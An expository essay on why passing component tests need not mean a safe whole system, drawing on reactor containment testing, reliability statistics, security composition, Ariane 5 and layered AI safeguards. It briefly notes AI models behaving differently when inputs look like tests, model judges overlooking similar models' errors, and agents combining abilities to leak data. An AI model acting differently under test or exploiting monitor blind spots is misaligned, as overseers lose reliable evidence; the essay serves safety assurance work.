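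NuScale later submitted a larger design, whose core produces 250 megawatts of heat instead of 160. In the 2025 evaluation, also titled *Engineered Safety Features*, the staff found that the same exemption "would be justified" but did not grant it. Each applicant for a construction permit or combined licence must request it and show that it applies. If the design has changed in a way that affects the grounds for the exemption, the applicant must provide a new justification.

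The larger design requires somewhat less local testing. It has 46 penetrations, and the valves on the main steam and feedwater lines need no Type C test because the steam generator piping inside the vessel forms a closed barrier. Operators may also choose the Option B schedule, which starts with local tests at least every 30 months and allows longer intervals after two consecutive good results. The 2020 approval assumed a test of every penetration at every refuelling. The staff accepted the change without asking for a whole-vessel test in return. That is a reasonable reading of Option B, but Option B was written for plants that also run Type A tests.

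### Why this design could make the request

NuScale's argument would not work for most operating plants. Their containments are large structures with many compartments, and inspectors cannot reach some of the steel. A leak could develop there without anyone seeing it, and the NRC staff described the Type A test as a way to find such leaks. Inspectors can reach every part of NuScale's vessel, and the code requires them to examine all of it every ten years.

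The small number of openings also helps, but it matters more that engineers can list them all. Every flange has a port between its two seals for the Type B test. The isolation valves are outside the vessel, where technicians can maintain and test them without going in. If the list is complete and the wall is tight, the local leak rates add up to the total.

The sum of the local results is right only if each result still holds when the whole vessel is under pressure. This is fairly easy to arrange for the valves, because a Type C test already pushes gas against them as an accident would. The flange results hold only if the bolts are tight enough to keep the faces together at full pressure. NuScale could calculate the tension needed and test the joints once with water, but workers have to reproduce that tension every time they close the vessel.

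## When do passing parts guarantee a passing whole?

NuScale's case depended on the claim that engineers can calculate the leakage of its whole vessel from local results. That calculation works if the engineers have a complete list of the places where air can escape, if they test each part under the load it would meet in an accident, if the separate leaks add up to the total, and if the test neither changes the part nor makes it behave differently from usual.

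If a place that leaks is missing from the list, the calculated total is lower than the real one. In a conventional containment, the local tests leave out the walls and welds. A list can also go out of date, for instance if workers drill a hole for a new cable and nobody adds it to the test programme. Someone has to examine the structure or pressurise all of it to detect leaks at unlisted places, because running the listed tests more often only rechecks the places already on the list.

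The lid at Hatch 1 did not meet the condition about load. It passed its local test and then leaked under full pressure. Electrical parts can fail in the same way. A siren that sounds on a 9-volt bench supply may stay silent when a long, thin wire delivers only 7 volts to it.

Leaks add up because each one is so small that it hardly affects the pressure driving the others. If one were big enough to lower the pressure, the others would slow down and the sum would err on the safe side by overstating the total. Many other hazards don't add up like this. A bottle of bleach and a bottle of acidic cleaner each give off very little gas, but mixing them releases chlorine, and adding up measurements of the separate bottles would not predict this.

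Repairs made just before a test, like those at Kewaunee, are the most obvious way to violate the last condition. Unlike a valve, a security guard who knows the date of an inspection can react to being tested, and an AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

### What clean component tests add up to

A single test can measure leakage, but many systems either work or fail on each occasion, so the evidence is a count of successes. According to *The design of optimum component test plans* (1994), testing the whole system is often not feasible, and engineers commonly infer its reliability from component tests. They have a neat result for the simplest kind of system, in which every part must work.

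Take the smoke alarm again, and write *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the chances that the detector, the wire and the siren work on a given occasion. If they fail independently, and the alarm works whenever all three do, its reliability is *R* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃. Suppose the electrician tests each part *n* times and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean record is

*p*₁ⁿ × *p*₂ⁿ × *p*₃ⁿ = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃)ⁿ = *R*ⁿ

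The separate values have dropped out. An alarm with one weak part and an alarm with three slightly weak parts had the same chance of producing this record, as long as their overall reliability is the same. As with clean trials of the whole alarm, the 95 per cent lower bound comes from setting *R*ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives

*R* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 300 this is about 0.990, so 300 clean tests of each part support the same claim as 300 clean integrated tests, that the alarm works at least 99.0 per cent of the time.

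The number of parts makes no difference. Multiplying the separate bounds for the three parts, 99.0 per cent each, gives 97.0 per cent, which is too low because it supposes that all three parts are as bad as their own records allow. An alarm with three parts that bad would have had about one chance in 8,000 of passing all 900 tests.

The independence assumption does little harm here. If a shared cause such as a power cut makes several parts fail together, the alarm does slightly better than the formula predicts, because the failures happen on the same occasions. In a system with backup parts, shared causes make the system do worse than the formula predicts.

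The least-tested part sets the bound. If the electrician tests the siren only 50 times, the bound falls to 0.05^(1/50), or 94.2 per cent, however often she tests the rest, because all the weakness could be in the siren. According to Easterling's *On the design of component test plans based on system reliability objectives*, testing every part equally often minimises the total cost for a given level of risk.

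Real test records usually contain some failures. *Calculation of Lower Confidence Bounds on System Reliability* (Michalowicz, 1984) describes a standard way to handle them, the Lindstrom–Madden method, for weapons such as nuclear projectiles, which are too expensive to fire in large numbers. One example has three parts, tested 25, 50 and 63 times. Multiplying their observed success rates gives a system reliability of 96 per cent. The method then treats the system as if it had been tested 25 times, the same number as its least-tested part. Four per cent of 25 is one failure, so the component records count as 24 successes in 25 system tests. The usual formula for a single component then gives a 90 per cent lower confidence bound of 85.3 per cent on the system's reliability.

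Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, proved that this method errs on the safe side and is exact in some cases, including when there are no failures. The error can be small even with little data. For three parts tested 10, 12 and 30 times, with three failures in the second, the method gives a lower bound of 50.0 per cent, and they calculated that the best possible bound is below 52.5 per cent.

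Planners can also use the calculation to decide how many tests to run. Mazumdar's *An Optimum Procedure for Component Testing* (1977) proposes accepting a system if the total number of component failures is at most *k*. The test plan then keeps the risks of accepting a bad system and of rejecting a good one below chosen limits, at the lowest cost. Easterling describes a more common practice, in which planners divide the system's goal among its components and test each against its share. This can take more tests than necessary. If the alarm's goal is 97 per cent, each of its three parts would have to demonstrate about 99 per cent, which takes almost 300 clean tests per part. Testing against the goal for the whole alarm takes only 99 clean tests of each part.

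### The failure that component tests never see

All these calculations assume that the system works whenever its parts do. Harris and Soms include this assumption in their definition of the systems they study. It is false for interaction failures, in which every part works but the system fails.

Suppose that, even when all three parts work, the alarm fails with probability *q* because of a mismatch between them. Its real reliability is then *R* × (1 − *q*). The chance of a clean record in the component tests is still *R*ⁿ, which does not depend on *q*, so the record carries no information about *q*. After 300 clean tests of each part, the formula gives a lower bound of 99.0 per cent, but if *q* is 10 per cent, the alarm works at most 90 per cent of the time. If the detector sends pulses and the siren needs a steady voltage, *q* is 100 per cent and the alarm never sounds, however many clean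 tests each part has passed.

Integrated tests do depend on *q*. Suppose the electrician adds 30 clean integrated tests to her 300 clean tests of each part. The bound is then 0.05^(1/30), or 90.5 per cent, the same as the 30 integrated tests would give alone and well below the 99 per cent or so that one might expect from the combined evidence. The component tests don't raise it because, in the worst case, the parts are perfect and all the weakness is in *q*, and perfect parts pass any number of component tests. They can raise the bound only if she has a separate reason to believe that *q* is small.

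Maranzano and Spall (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests*, combine subsystem and full-system test results in one reliability estimate, and illustrate the method on an aircraft-missile system and a low-pressure coolant injection system. The method assumes that the arrangement of the subsystems, such as series or parallel, is known. That is reasonable for hardware whose layout engineers know well, but the component tests contribute to the estimate only because of this assumption.

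### Proving that the parts fit

A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a given kind of interaction failure. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a component's specification states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about everything connected to it. The engineer proves that each component meets its guarantee if its assumptions are true, then "discharges" the assumptions by showing that the other components make them true.

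The alarm's detector might guarantee a steady 9 volts whenever there is smoke, assuming nothing connected to it draws more than 50 milliamps. The siren might guarantee a loud tone, assuming it receives a steady 9 volts, and guarantee that it never draws more than 30 milliamps. If the wire loses almost no voltage, each assumption follows from the other component's guarantee. If the detector's specification had guaranteed only short pulses, the engineer could not have shown that the siren's assumption held, and would have found the mismatch before buying any parts.

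This reasoning looks circular, because the detector and the siren each work only if the other does. *Composing Specifications* (1993), by the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, shows when such reasoning is valid and when it is not.

Suppose two devices are wired to each other. One guarantees never to send a 1, assuming that it never receives a 2. The other guarantees never to send a 2, assuming that it never receives a 1. So neither signal is ever sent. The same reasoning fails if "never" is replaced with "eventually". One device then guarantees to send a 1 eventually, assuming that it eventually receives a 2, and the other guarantees to send a 2 eventually, assuming that it eventually receives a 1. A device that waits for its signal and then replies meets this specification. But if both devices wait, neither sends anything, even though each guarantee seemed to establish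 the other's assumption.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) explains the difference. A "never" guarantee can only be broken at a particular moment. The first device to break its guarantee would do so while its own assumption was still true, which its specification rules out. A failure to do something "eventually" happens at no particular moment, so no device fails first. Computer scientists call the "never" kind a safety property (something bad does not happen) and the "eventually" kind a liveness property (something good does happen). The main theorem in the 1993 paper allows guarantees of both kinds but requires the assumptions about the surroundings to be safety properties.

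Most systems need liveness, since a smoke alarm with no battery meets the requirement never to give a false alarm. Engineers can often get around the restriction by adding a time limit. "The detector sends a signal within ten seconds of smoke" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment.

This kind of reasoning can also show that a component works in its system even though it would fail a harsh test by itself. Abadi and Lamport describe a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. One process changes *a* and the other changes *b*. Starting from 12 and 18, the second process reduces 18 to 6, the first reduces 12 to 6, and both stop at the answer. Suppose a programmer rewrites the first process so that it copies *b* and then subtracts the copy from *a*. If a component test changed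 *b* at random between those two steps, the process would subtract an old value and fail. The test would be wrong to reject it, because in the real program the second process never changes *b* while *a* is larger.

The proof covers only the assumptions that someone has written down. If nobody recorded that the siren needs a steady voltage, the proof would succeed even if an unsteady voltage kept the alarm silent. For an AI model, engineers usually can't prove the guarantee either, so they have to rely on tests of its behavior. Even for ordinary programs, the method can take more effort than it is worth. Lamport titled a paper on the subject *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*.

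### Two machines that keep a secret until someone connects them

A system can fail some requirements even when every component meets them exactly. The best-known examples come from computer security. *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a US government paper, describes "the composition problem" as working out a system's security from the properties of its components.

When people with and without security clearance share a computer, noninterference requires that commands from cleared users have no effect on what uncleared users see. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens to such requirements when systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a later report that McCullough co-wrote, gives a counterexample to the claim that parts meeting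 a requirement guarantee a whole that meets it. The counterexample uses deducibility security, a related requirement suited to machines that behave partly at random. A machine meets it if nothing an uncleared user sees can rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

Machine A counts the secret messages that enter and leave it, including messages of its own that it sends at unpredictable times. At some point it publicly announces "stop" and then whether the count was odd or even. An uncleared user who sees "odd" learns nothing about what cleared users have typed, because the machine's own messages could have made the count odd. Machine B works the same way, except that it stops when it receives a "stop" signal from outside, and both machines are secure.

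Now someone connects them so that A's secret messages and its "stop" signal go to B, and B's secret messages go to A. Every message between the machines adds one to both counts. If they exchange four messages and nobody else sends anything, both announce "even". If a cleared user also types one secret message into A, then A announces "odd" and B announces "even". The uncleared user sees the mismatch and can tell that a cleared user has typed something. The machines' own messages hid the cleared users' activity from anyone watching a single machine. But both machines count those messages, so the messages cancel out when the uncleared user compares the announcements.

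This is an interaction failure in the strict sense, because both machines meet their specifications. Only a little information escapes here, but Brackin and colleagues point out that it is not hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

Secrecy is also awkward to test. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain that noninterference is not a property of any single run, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what else the system could have done. They describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A modified version that always outputs the secret bit produces only runs that the original could also produce. A tester who judged each run separately would therefore pass it, even though it reveals the secret every time. The tester has to compare runs with different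 secrets. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) shows that Abadi and Lamport's principle does not apply to requirements like this, because it covers only requirements that each run meets or breaks by itself.

Researchers found two ways to recover a guarantee. One is to require each component to have a stricter property. McCullough proposed restrictiveness, under which a secret input must not change anything that affects the machine's later public behaviour. Machine B lacks this property because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes what it announces. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, reports that when systems with this property are connected, the combined system has it too.

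The other way to get a guarantee is to restrict how the systems are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives composition as long as there is no feedback, meaning that signals run from one system to the next and never return. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves it. McLean found that most of a family of related properties survive when one system feeds another, but not when the second also feeds the first. AI agents that work together usually reply to one another, so a ban on feedback would probably exclude most of them.

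### Abilities that are dangerous only together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies a much simpler argument to AI agents. Suppose a company has one agent that can read customer records and another that can send email to anyone. Customer records must not leave the company. The first agent can't leak them on its own because it has no way to send anything, and the second can't because it has no records to send, but together they can.

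This is a conjunctive dependency, a result that needs two or more abilities together. Spera represents it as a rule: *read* and *send* together give *leak*. The "closure" of a set of abilities is everything that someone can reach from it by applying such rules repeatedly. {*read*} and {*send*} are each their own closure, so both agents are safe. The closure of {*read*, *send*} is {*read*, *send*, *leak*}, so the pair is unsafe. This example is the whole proof of the main theorem, which states that combining two safe sets of abilities can produce an unsafe set.

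Spera also shows that the problem cannot arise if every rule has only one condition. One of the two agents could then reach alone anything they could reach together. So component checks are enough for dangers that depend on a single ability, provided the checks find that ability.

The theorem refutes the rule that a combination of safe agents is always safe, since one counterexample is enough. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine harmless permissions, but argues that the point matters for AI products built from separately checked parts. That seems right, but Spera goes too far in writing that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". The company could remove the danger by letting the second agent send email only to colleagues. But it can't find the danger by testing each agent more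 thoroughly for the forbidden result, because neither agent can produce that result alone.

The theorem does not show how often such combinations occur in practice. Spera reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 records of AI agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, contained at least one conjunctive dependency (47.4 per cent in one benchmark and 36.5 per cent in the other). But these are mostly the ordinary dependencies of any complicated task, like needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, and Spera says they are not evidence of safety incidents. For one of the benchmarks, an automatic rule identified the dependencies and people checked only a tenth of the records. Experiments are needed to find out how often combined AI models do harm that none would do alone.

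Combinations can still be safe under the theorem, and Spera gives a test for identifying the unsafe ones. An analyst lists the smallest sets of abilities that lead to a forbidden result, such as {*read*, *send*}. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled abilities include one of those sets. Making the list can be very slow for a large system, but the analyst does it only once, and checking each new group against it is quick.

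Under these rules, taking abilities away never makes a safe group unsafe. So if the pooled abilities of all the agents pass a safety check, every smaller group is safe too. With 20 agents, there is then no need to check the 190 pairs, or any of the more than a million possible groups, separately.

Checking agents only in pairs can miss a danger, because a forbidden result might need three abilities, each held by a different agent. Spera's companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), tries to illustrate this with a telephone company's customer service. A billing agent and a payment agent are each safe alone, but combining one ability from each unlocks something forbidden. The paper states that every pair of agents is safe and that the combination would pass a pairwise check. This must be a mistake, because the unsafe combination is itself a pair.

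### What a certificate would have to contain

These results suggest how a component's safety certificate could help someone assembling a system. A certificate that records only that the component passed its tests cannot be combined with another. Under Spera's scheme, a certificate would list the component's abilities, and the assembler would pool the lists and compare them with the known dangerous sets. In assume-guarantee reasoning, it would state the component's assumptions, and the assembler would have to show that each one holds. For secrecy, it could certify restrictiveness, and the assembler would only need to connect the components as the theorem requires.

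Each rule depends on the certificate being complete. An ability missing from an agent's list has the same effect as a leak path missing from a containment's test programme. Such gaps are likely, because an agent that can run code can do far more than its list of tools suggests. The list of dangerous sets must also be complete, but an analyst can only include combinations that somebody has thought of.

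Spera's rules also treat an ability as something an agent either has or lacks. A real agent might succeed at a task one time in ten, and Spera leaves such unreliable abilities as an open problem. Under the rules, adding a component can only add abilities, so they can't represent a filter that stops customer records from leaving. An analyst who followed them would reject the company's two agents even if a good filter made the pair safe. To count the filter as a safeguard, the company would need evidence that it works on the messages these two agents produce.

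## Can backup safeguards be tested one at a time?

Suppose the company adds a filter to its outgoing email and also trains the email agent to refuse to send customer records. A record then leaks only if the agent fails to refuse and the filter fails to catch it. Each added safeguard is another chance to stop the leak, unlike an added part in a chain where every part must work, which is another thing that can break. Two isolation valves in series on a containment pipe back each other up in the same way.

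The company could test its safeguards one at a time. Suppose it makes 10,000 attempts to get a record out, and the agent fails to refuse 100 of them. It then tests the filter on another 10,000 attempts, and the filter misses 100. Each safeguard has a miss rate of 1 per cent, but the company still doesn't know how many attempts would get past both. If the filter misses exactly the attempts that the agent lets through, 1 in 100 succeeds and the filter adds nothing. If the filter catches all of those, none succeeds. The separate tests would give the same results in either case.

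The chance that both fail is the product of the two rates, 0.01 × 0.01 or 1 in 10,000, only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure by the agent makes a failure by the filter neither more nor less likely. Common-cause failures, in which several components fail for one shared reason, are not independent. If a house's two sirens run off the same fuse, a blown fuse silences both, even though each passes every bench test. Likewise, if the company trained the agent and the filter on the same sample of records, and the sample left out an old format for customer numbers, both may miss records in that format.

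### What a shared cause costs

The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for common causes. It splits each component's failures into a fraction *β* (beta) that come from a shared cause, which defeats all the backups at once, and a remainder that happen independently. If each of two safeguards misses a share *Q* of attempts, the share that both miss is very nearly

*βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)²

With *Q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and the independent misses contribute 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or 1 in 925, which is almost eleven times the rate obtained by multiplying the individual miss rates. The table gives the results for other values of *β*, with every safeguard having a 1 per cent miss rate.

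| Share of misses with a common cause (*β*) | Two safeguards let through | Three safeguards let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of the misses have a common cause, a third safeguard adds almost no protection, because the shared cause defeats it too. Halving that share, *β*, to 5 per cent would help much more, since two safeguards would then let through about 1 in 1,700.

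Safeguards can also fail together without any shared defect, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts are hard, and each safeguard misses one in five of the hard ones at random and catches everything else. Each has a miss rate of 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. Both miss 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 of all attempts, which is 1 in 500. In general,

P(both miss) = *Q*₁ × *Q*₂ + covariance

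where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the two miss rates. The covariance is positive if the safeguards tend to miss the same cases and negative if they tend to miss different ones. Two safeguards with opposite weaknesses can therefore do better than multiplication predicts. Separate tests measure *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ but say nothing about the covariance, just as they say nothing about *β*.

### The valves at North Anna

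Dey and colleagues compared this kind of prediction with test results from 392 isolation valves at the two North Anna reactors, from the mid-1980s to 1993. The leaks that mattered most were those in which every valve on one path leaked more than the equipment could measure, so nobody could put an upper limit on the leakage from the containment. Assuming that valves fail independently, they used the failure rate of single valves and the layout of the pipes to predict one such leak in about 26 unit-years (a unit-year is one reactor operating for one year), but three occurred in 27 unit-years.

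This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with about one leak expected, chance alone would produce three or more roughly 9 per cent of the time. The exposure is also uncertain. An appendix to the same report lists the three leaks over 11 refuelling shutdowns, which is only about 16 unit-years at 18 months per refuelling cycle. The figure of 27 unit-years probably includes early years for which the analysts had no valve records. Over 16 unit-years, chance would produce three or more leaks about 3 per cent of the time.

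The evidence that individual valves failed repeatedly is firmer. If failures had been independent, about three of the 392 valves would have had two very large leaks during the period, and probably none would have had three, but 11 valves had two and 3 valves had three. Dey and colleagues estimated that a failed valve had about a one in three chance of failing again within the next two shutdowns. They concluded that assuming independence understates multiple failures. They traced some early large leaks to machining errors that wore down the valves' seats, a cause that could easily affect more than one valve.

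Repeat failures did not account for all three of the leaks. When the analysts simulated the plant with repeat failures but no other link between valves on the same pipe, at least one path was open at about 8 per cent of shutdowns. The real figure was 3 in 11, or 27 per cent. To match it, they had to assume that whenever a valve failed, there was a 5.5 per cent chance that its whole penetration failed with it. About 3 per cent of valves were in a failed state at a typical simulated shutdown, so this assumption roughly triples the chance that a failed valve's partner has failed too. But they chose the 5.5 per cent to reproduce three events, so it is only as reliable as an estimate based on three events can be. At Grand Gulf they arrived at a similar figure, 6 per cent, from a single event in five shutdowns.

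The backups usually worked, however. After mid-1988, technicians at North Anna still found as many as ten valves with very large leaks at a single shutdown, but in every case another valve on the same path was tight or nearly tight.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI safeguards often consist of language models that check other language models, so it matters whether different models fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company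 agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

These figures show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong, so they can't be converted into a value of *β*. They matter most when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and so overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider. A monitor might overlook a similar model's errors for the same reason.

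*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of this correlation comes from the way the study defines an error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome, because the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters worked independently and always answered about 50 per cent, both would be wrong by about +0.5 whenever the event did not happen and by about −0.5 whenever it did, so their errors would correlate almost perfectly.

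*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) counted joint failures. In 18,000 trial missions, one AI agent handed its work to another, and a fixed program judged whether each had met its requirements. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 36.3 per cent of missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were independent. On 90 per cent of the missions where either agent failed, the other failed too. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap in all six comparisons. Using a model from a different company did not reduce it further, although the team had predicted that it would.

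Some of the overlap may come from the handoff. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that when agents use each other's outputs, one agent can treat something another made up as a premise. A filter that reads the agent's own explanation of a message might have the same problem.

Each agent in these trials failed on more than a third of missions, and the overlap may be different for safeguards that miss 1 per cent. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that common measures of overlap depend on how often each agent fails, and can reverse which of two pairs looks more dependent. Still, the result is a good reason not to simply multiply component reliabilities, and Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite it as invalidating that method in their survey, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*.

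Models can also fail on different cases. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models from different developers read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard warnings, then decided each warning by majority vote. On substances with several warnings, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. If the two weaker models had failed independently, they would have failed together in about three runs, and the vote would have failed too. The vote failed in only one. All of the middle model's failures came from a single substance, which the weakest model evidently read correctly. The experiment covered only nine substances, so this may have been luck.

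The team also applied the beta-factor model, with *β* defined as a share of the best model's failures. Raising *β* from 0 to 100 per cent increased the upper estimate of the vote's failure rate only from 6.1 to 7.1 per cent, because the best model hardly ever failed. But this version of the beta-factor model leaves out shared causes that affect only the two weaker models, which could then outvote the best one. The step that combines the answers can also fail. The team calculated that if it failed on 5 per cent of requests, most of the trio's advantage over the middle model alone would disappear.

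The same question arises for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as they intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far seven of these techniques share seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. If all the techniques had exactly the same failure modes, combining them would add no protection. For example, a model that behaved well only when its input looked like a test could defeat every technique that judges a model by watching what it does. This kind of comparison can help developers avoid relying on two techniques with the same weakness, but finding a joint miss rate takes measurements.

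### Testing safeguards on the same cases

North Anna's technicians tested their valves one at a time, but they tested both valves on a pipe during the same shutdown and kept the results for each valve, so Dey and colleagues could see when both had failed together. The company can similarly make the same attempts against both safeguards and record each safeguard's result on each attempt. As before, the filter should get the messages that the agent actually produces.

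The company can also choose safeguards that are likely to fail differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results support running the filter on a different model from the agent's. A plain rule that blocks any message containing a customer number would probably have even less in common with the agent, because it uses no trained model. But if the person who wrote the rule forgot about the old number format, the rule would miss the same records as the agent.

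It is hard to know in advance how different two safeguards will turn out to be. At North Anna, analysts tried to predict valve failures from each valve's type, size and use, but these explained very little. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with safety-critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. They have little doubt that diverse backups make a system more reliable, but find it very difficult to quantify by how much. They conclude that diversity probably improves safety significantly but adds much less to confidence that the system is safe enough.

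A large enough shared test can supply some of that confidence. Suppose the company wants to show that no more than 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both safeguards. By the 3/*n* calculation for trials without a failure, it needs about 30,000 shared attempts in which at least one safeguard works every time. If it assumed that the safeguards fail independently, about 300 attempts against each without a miss would seem to be enough, because they would put each miss rate below about 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of 1 per cent is 1 in 10,000.

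The filter needs to be run only on the attempts that the agent fails to refuse, which would be about 300 of the 30,000 if the agent's miss rate is 1 per cent, and it has to catch every one of them. This saves a lot of work if people have to check the filter's verdicts by hand, but the company still has to make all 30,000 attempts against the agent.

A much smaller test can detect a large shared cause. If each safeguard misses 1 per cent of attempts, 5,000 shared attempts should produce about 0.5 joint misses if the safeguards fail independently and 5.4 if *β* is 10 per cent. The chance of seeing three or more joint misses is about 1 per cent in the first case and about 90 per cent in the second. Measuring the joint rate precisely takes far more attempts. Estimating a rate of 1 in 925 to within about 20 per cent would require about 100 joint misses, which means more than 90,000 attempts.

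The attempts also have to be substantially different from one another. Tunctürk and colleagues ran their models 270 times, but on only nine substances, and they acknowledge that the effective sample size could be as low as nine. When they counted substances instead of runs, they could no longer tell whether the vote was better or worse than the best model alone. Similarly, the company might learn little more from 30,000 rewordings of 50 requests than from the 50 requests themselves.

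A company with several safeguards may not be able to run all of them on every case, so it may have joint results for only some combinations. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a method for calculating the lowest reliability compatible with the measured joint results, without assuming any pattern of dependence. They applied it to a chain of four agents that must all succeed. With ten measured quantities, enough to cover each agent and each pair, the guaranteed reliability was only 24.6 per cent. With four more, the number of possible groups of three, it rose to 41.2 per cent.

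A common alternative is to assume a standard pattern of dependence and fit it to the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that more data can make this approach more misleading. Different patterns of joint failure can match the same measurements, so if the assumed pattern is wrong, a larger sample only narrows the range around the wrong answer. The beta-factor model has the same weakness because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every safeguard. It is useful for showing how much dependence could matter, but a company that has to vouch for its safeguards should count the cases they miss together.

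Even a good count is little evidence of how safeguards will hold up against deliberate attacks, and attackers have defeated combinations of safeguards that did well when tested one at a time. The company needs skilled people to attack the assembled safeguards, because a list of attempts fixed in advance can't include an attack that somebody invents after studying the safeguards.

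## How do engineers catch failures that arise between parts?

Attacking the assembled system can reveal failures that its parts do not show when tested alone. Engineers who build rockets, spacecraft and power stations also use several other methods, many of which they adopted or tightened after an accident or a near miss exposed a gap in their testing.

### A proven part on a new rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course less than 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. It steered using data from an inertial reference unit, which calculated the rocket's orientation and speed with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. Ariane 5 carried two units, one as a backup, with identical hardware and software. Engineers had taken the design almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well.

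*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss of the rocket to software that served no purpose after lift-off. The software aligned the inertial reference unit while the rocket stood on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would use the same software.

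Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A number that the software calculated from that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value its 16-bit format could hold. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had never happened.

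This was an interaction failure in the strict sense. The unit's specification required it to shut down after any such error, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. The designers had looked for numbers that might overflow and found seven. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three could never get near the limit. For the number that failed, this was true on Ariane 4's trajectory.

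The unit had passed component tests in environmental conditions harsher than any expected on Ariane 5, but nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers can't reproduce a rocket's acceleration on a bench, but they could have fed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while turning it on a moving table. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault.

The other chance to find it came in closed-loop simulations, in which the guidance computer steers a simulated rocket whose motion determines the next sensor readings. The project ran many of these for the whole flight with much of the real equipment connected, but engineers replaced the inertial units with software. That software reproduced what its programmers believed the units did, so it would not shut down for a reason they didn't know about.

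The project originally planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992. Engineers argued that the units had already passed qualification, that the test signals would be too imprecise to check the navigation software, that only a model could simulate equipment failures, and that the units ran on a faster cycle than the simulator. The Board called these arguments technically valid but thought the decision was wrong. The engineers could have shown the system's precision by analysis, and a less accurate simulation with the real units would still have tested whether the whole system worked on this rocket.

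The Board recommended complete closed-loop tests before every mission, with realistic input data and as much real equipment as technically feasible. The input matters as much as the equipment, because the real unit would have passed another test that used Ariane 4's trajectory. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the trajectory from the failed flight and reproduced the failure. The Board allowed stand-ins where using the real part is impractical, provided that someone first checks that earlier tests fully covered what the stand-in leaves out.

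### A mission tested in segments

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first uncrewed flight in December 2019, bound for the International Space Station. Soon after separating from its Atlas 5 rocket, it missed the engine firing meant to put it into a stable orbit. The rocket sets its clock correctly in the final part of the countdown, but the capsule had copied the time from the rocket's computer before then. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* reports that the capsule's clock was 11 hours off, so by that clock the time for the firing had long passed. Ground controllers commanded the firing themselves, but the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station and landed two days after launch.

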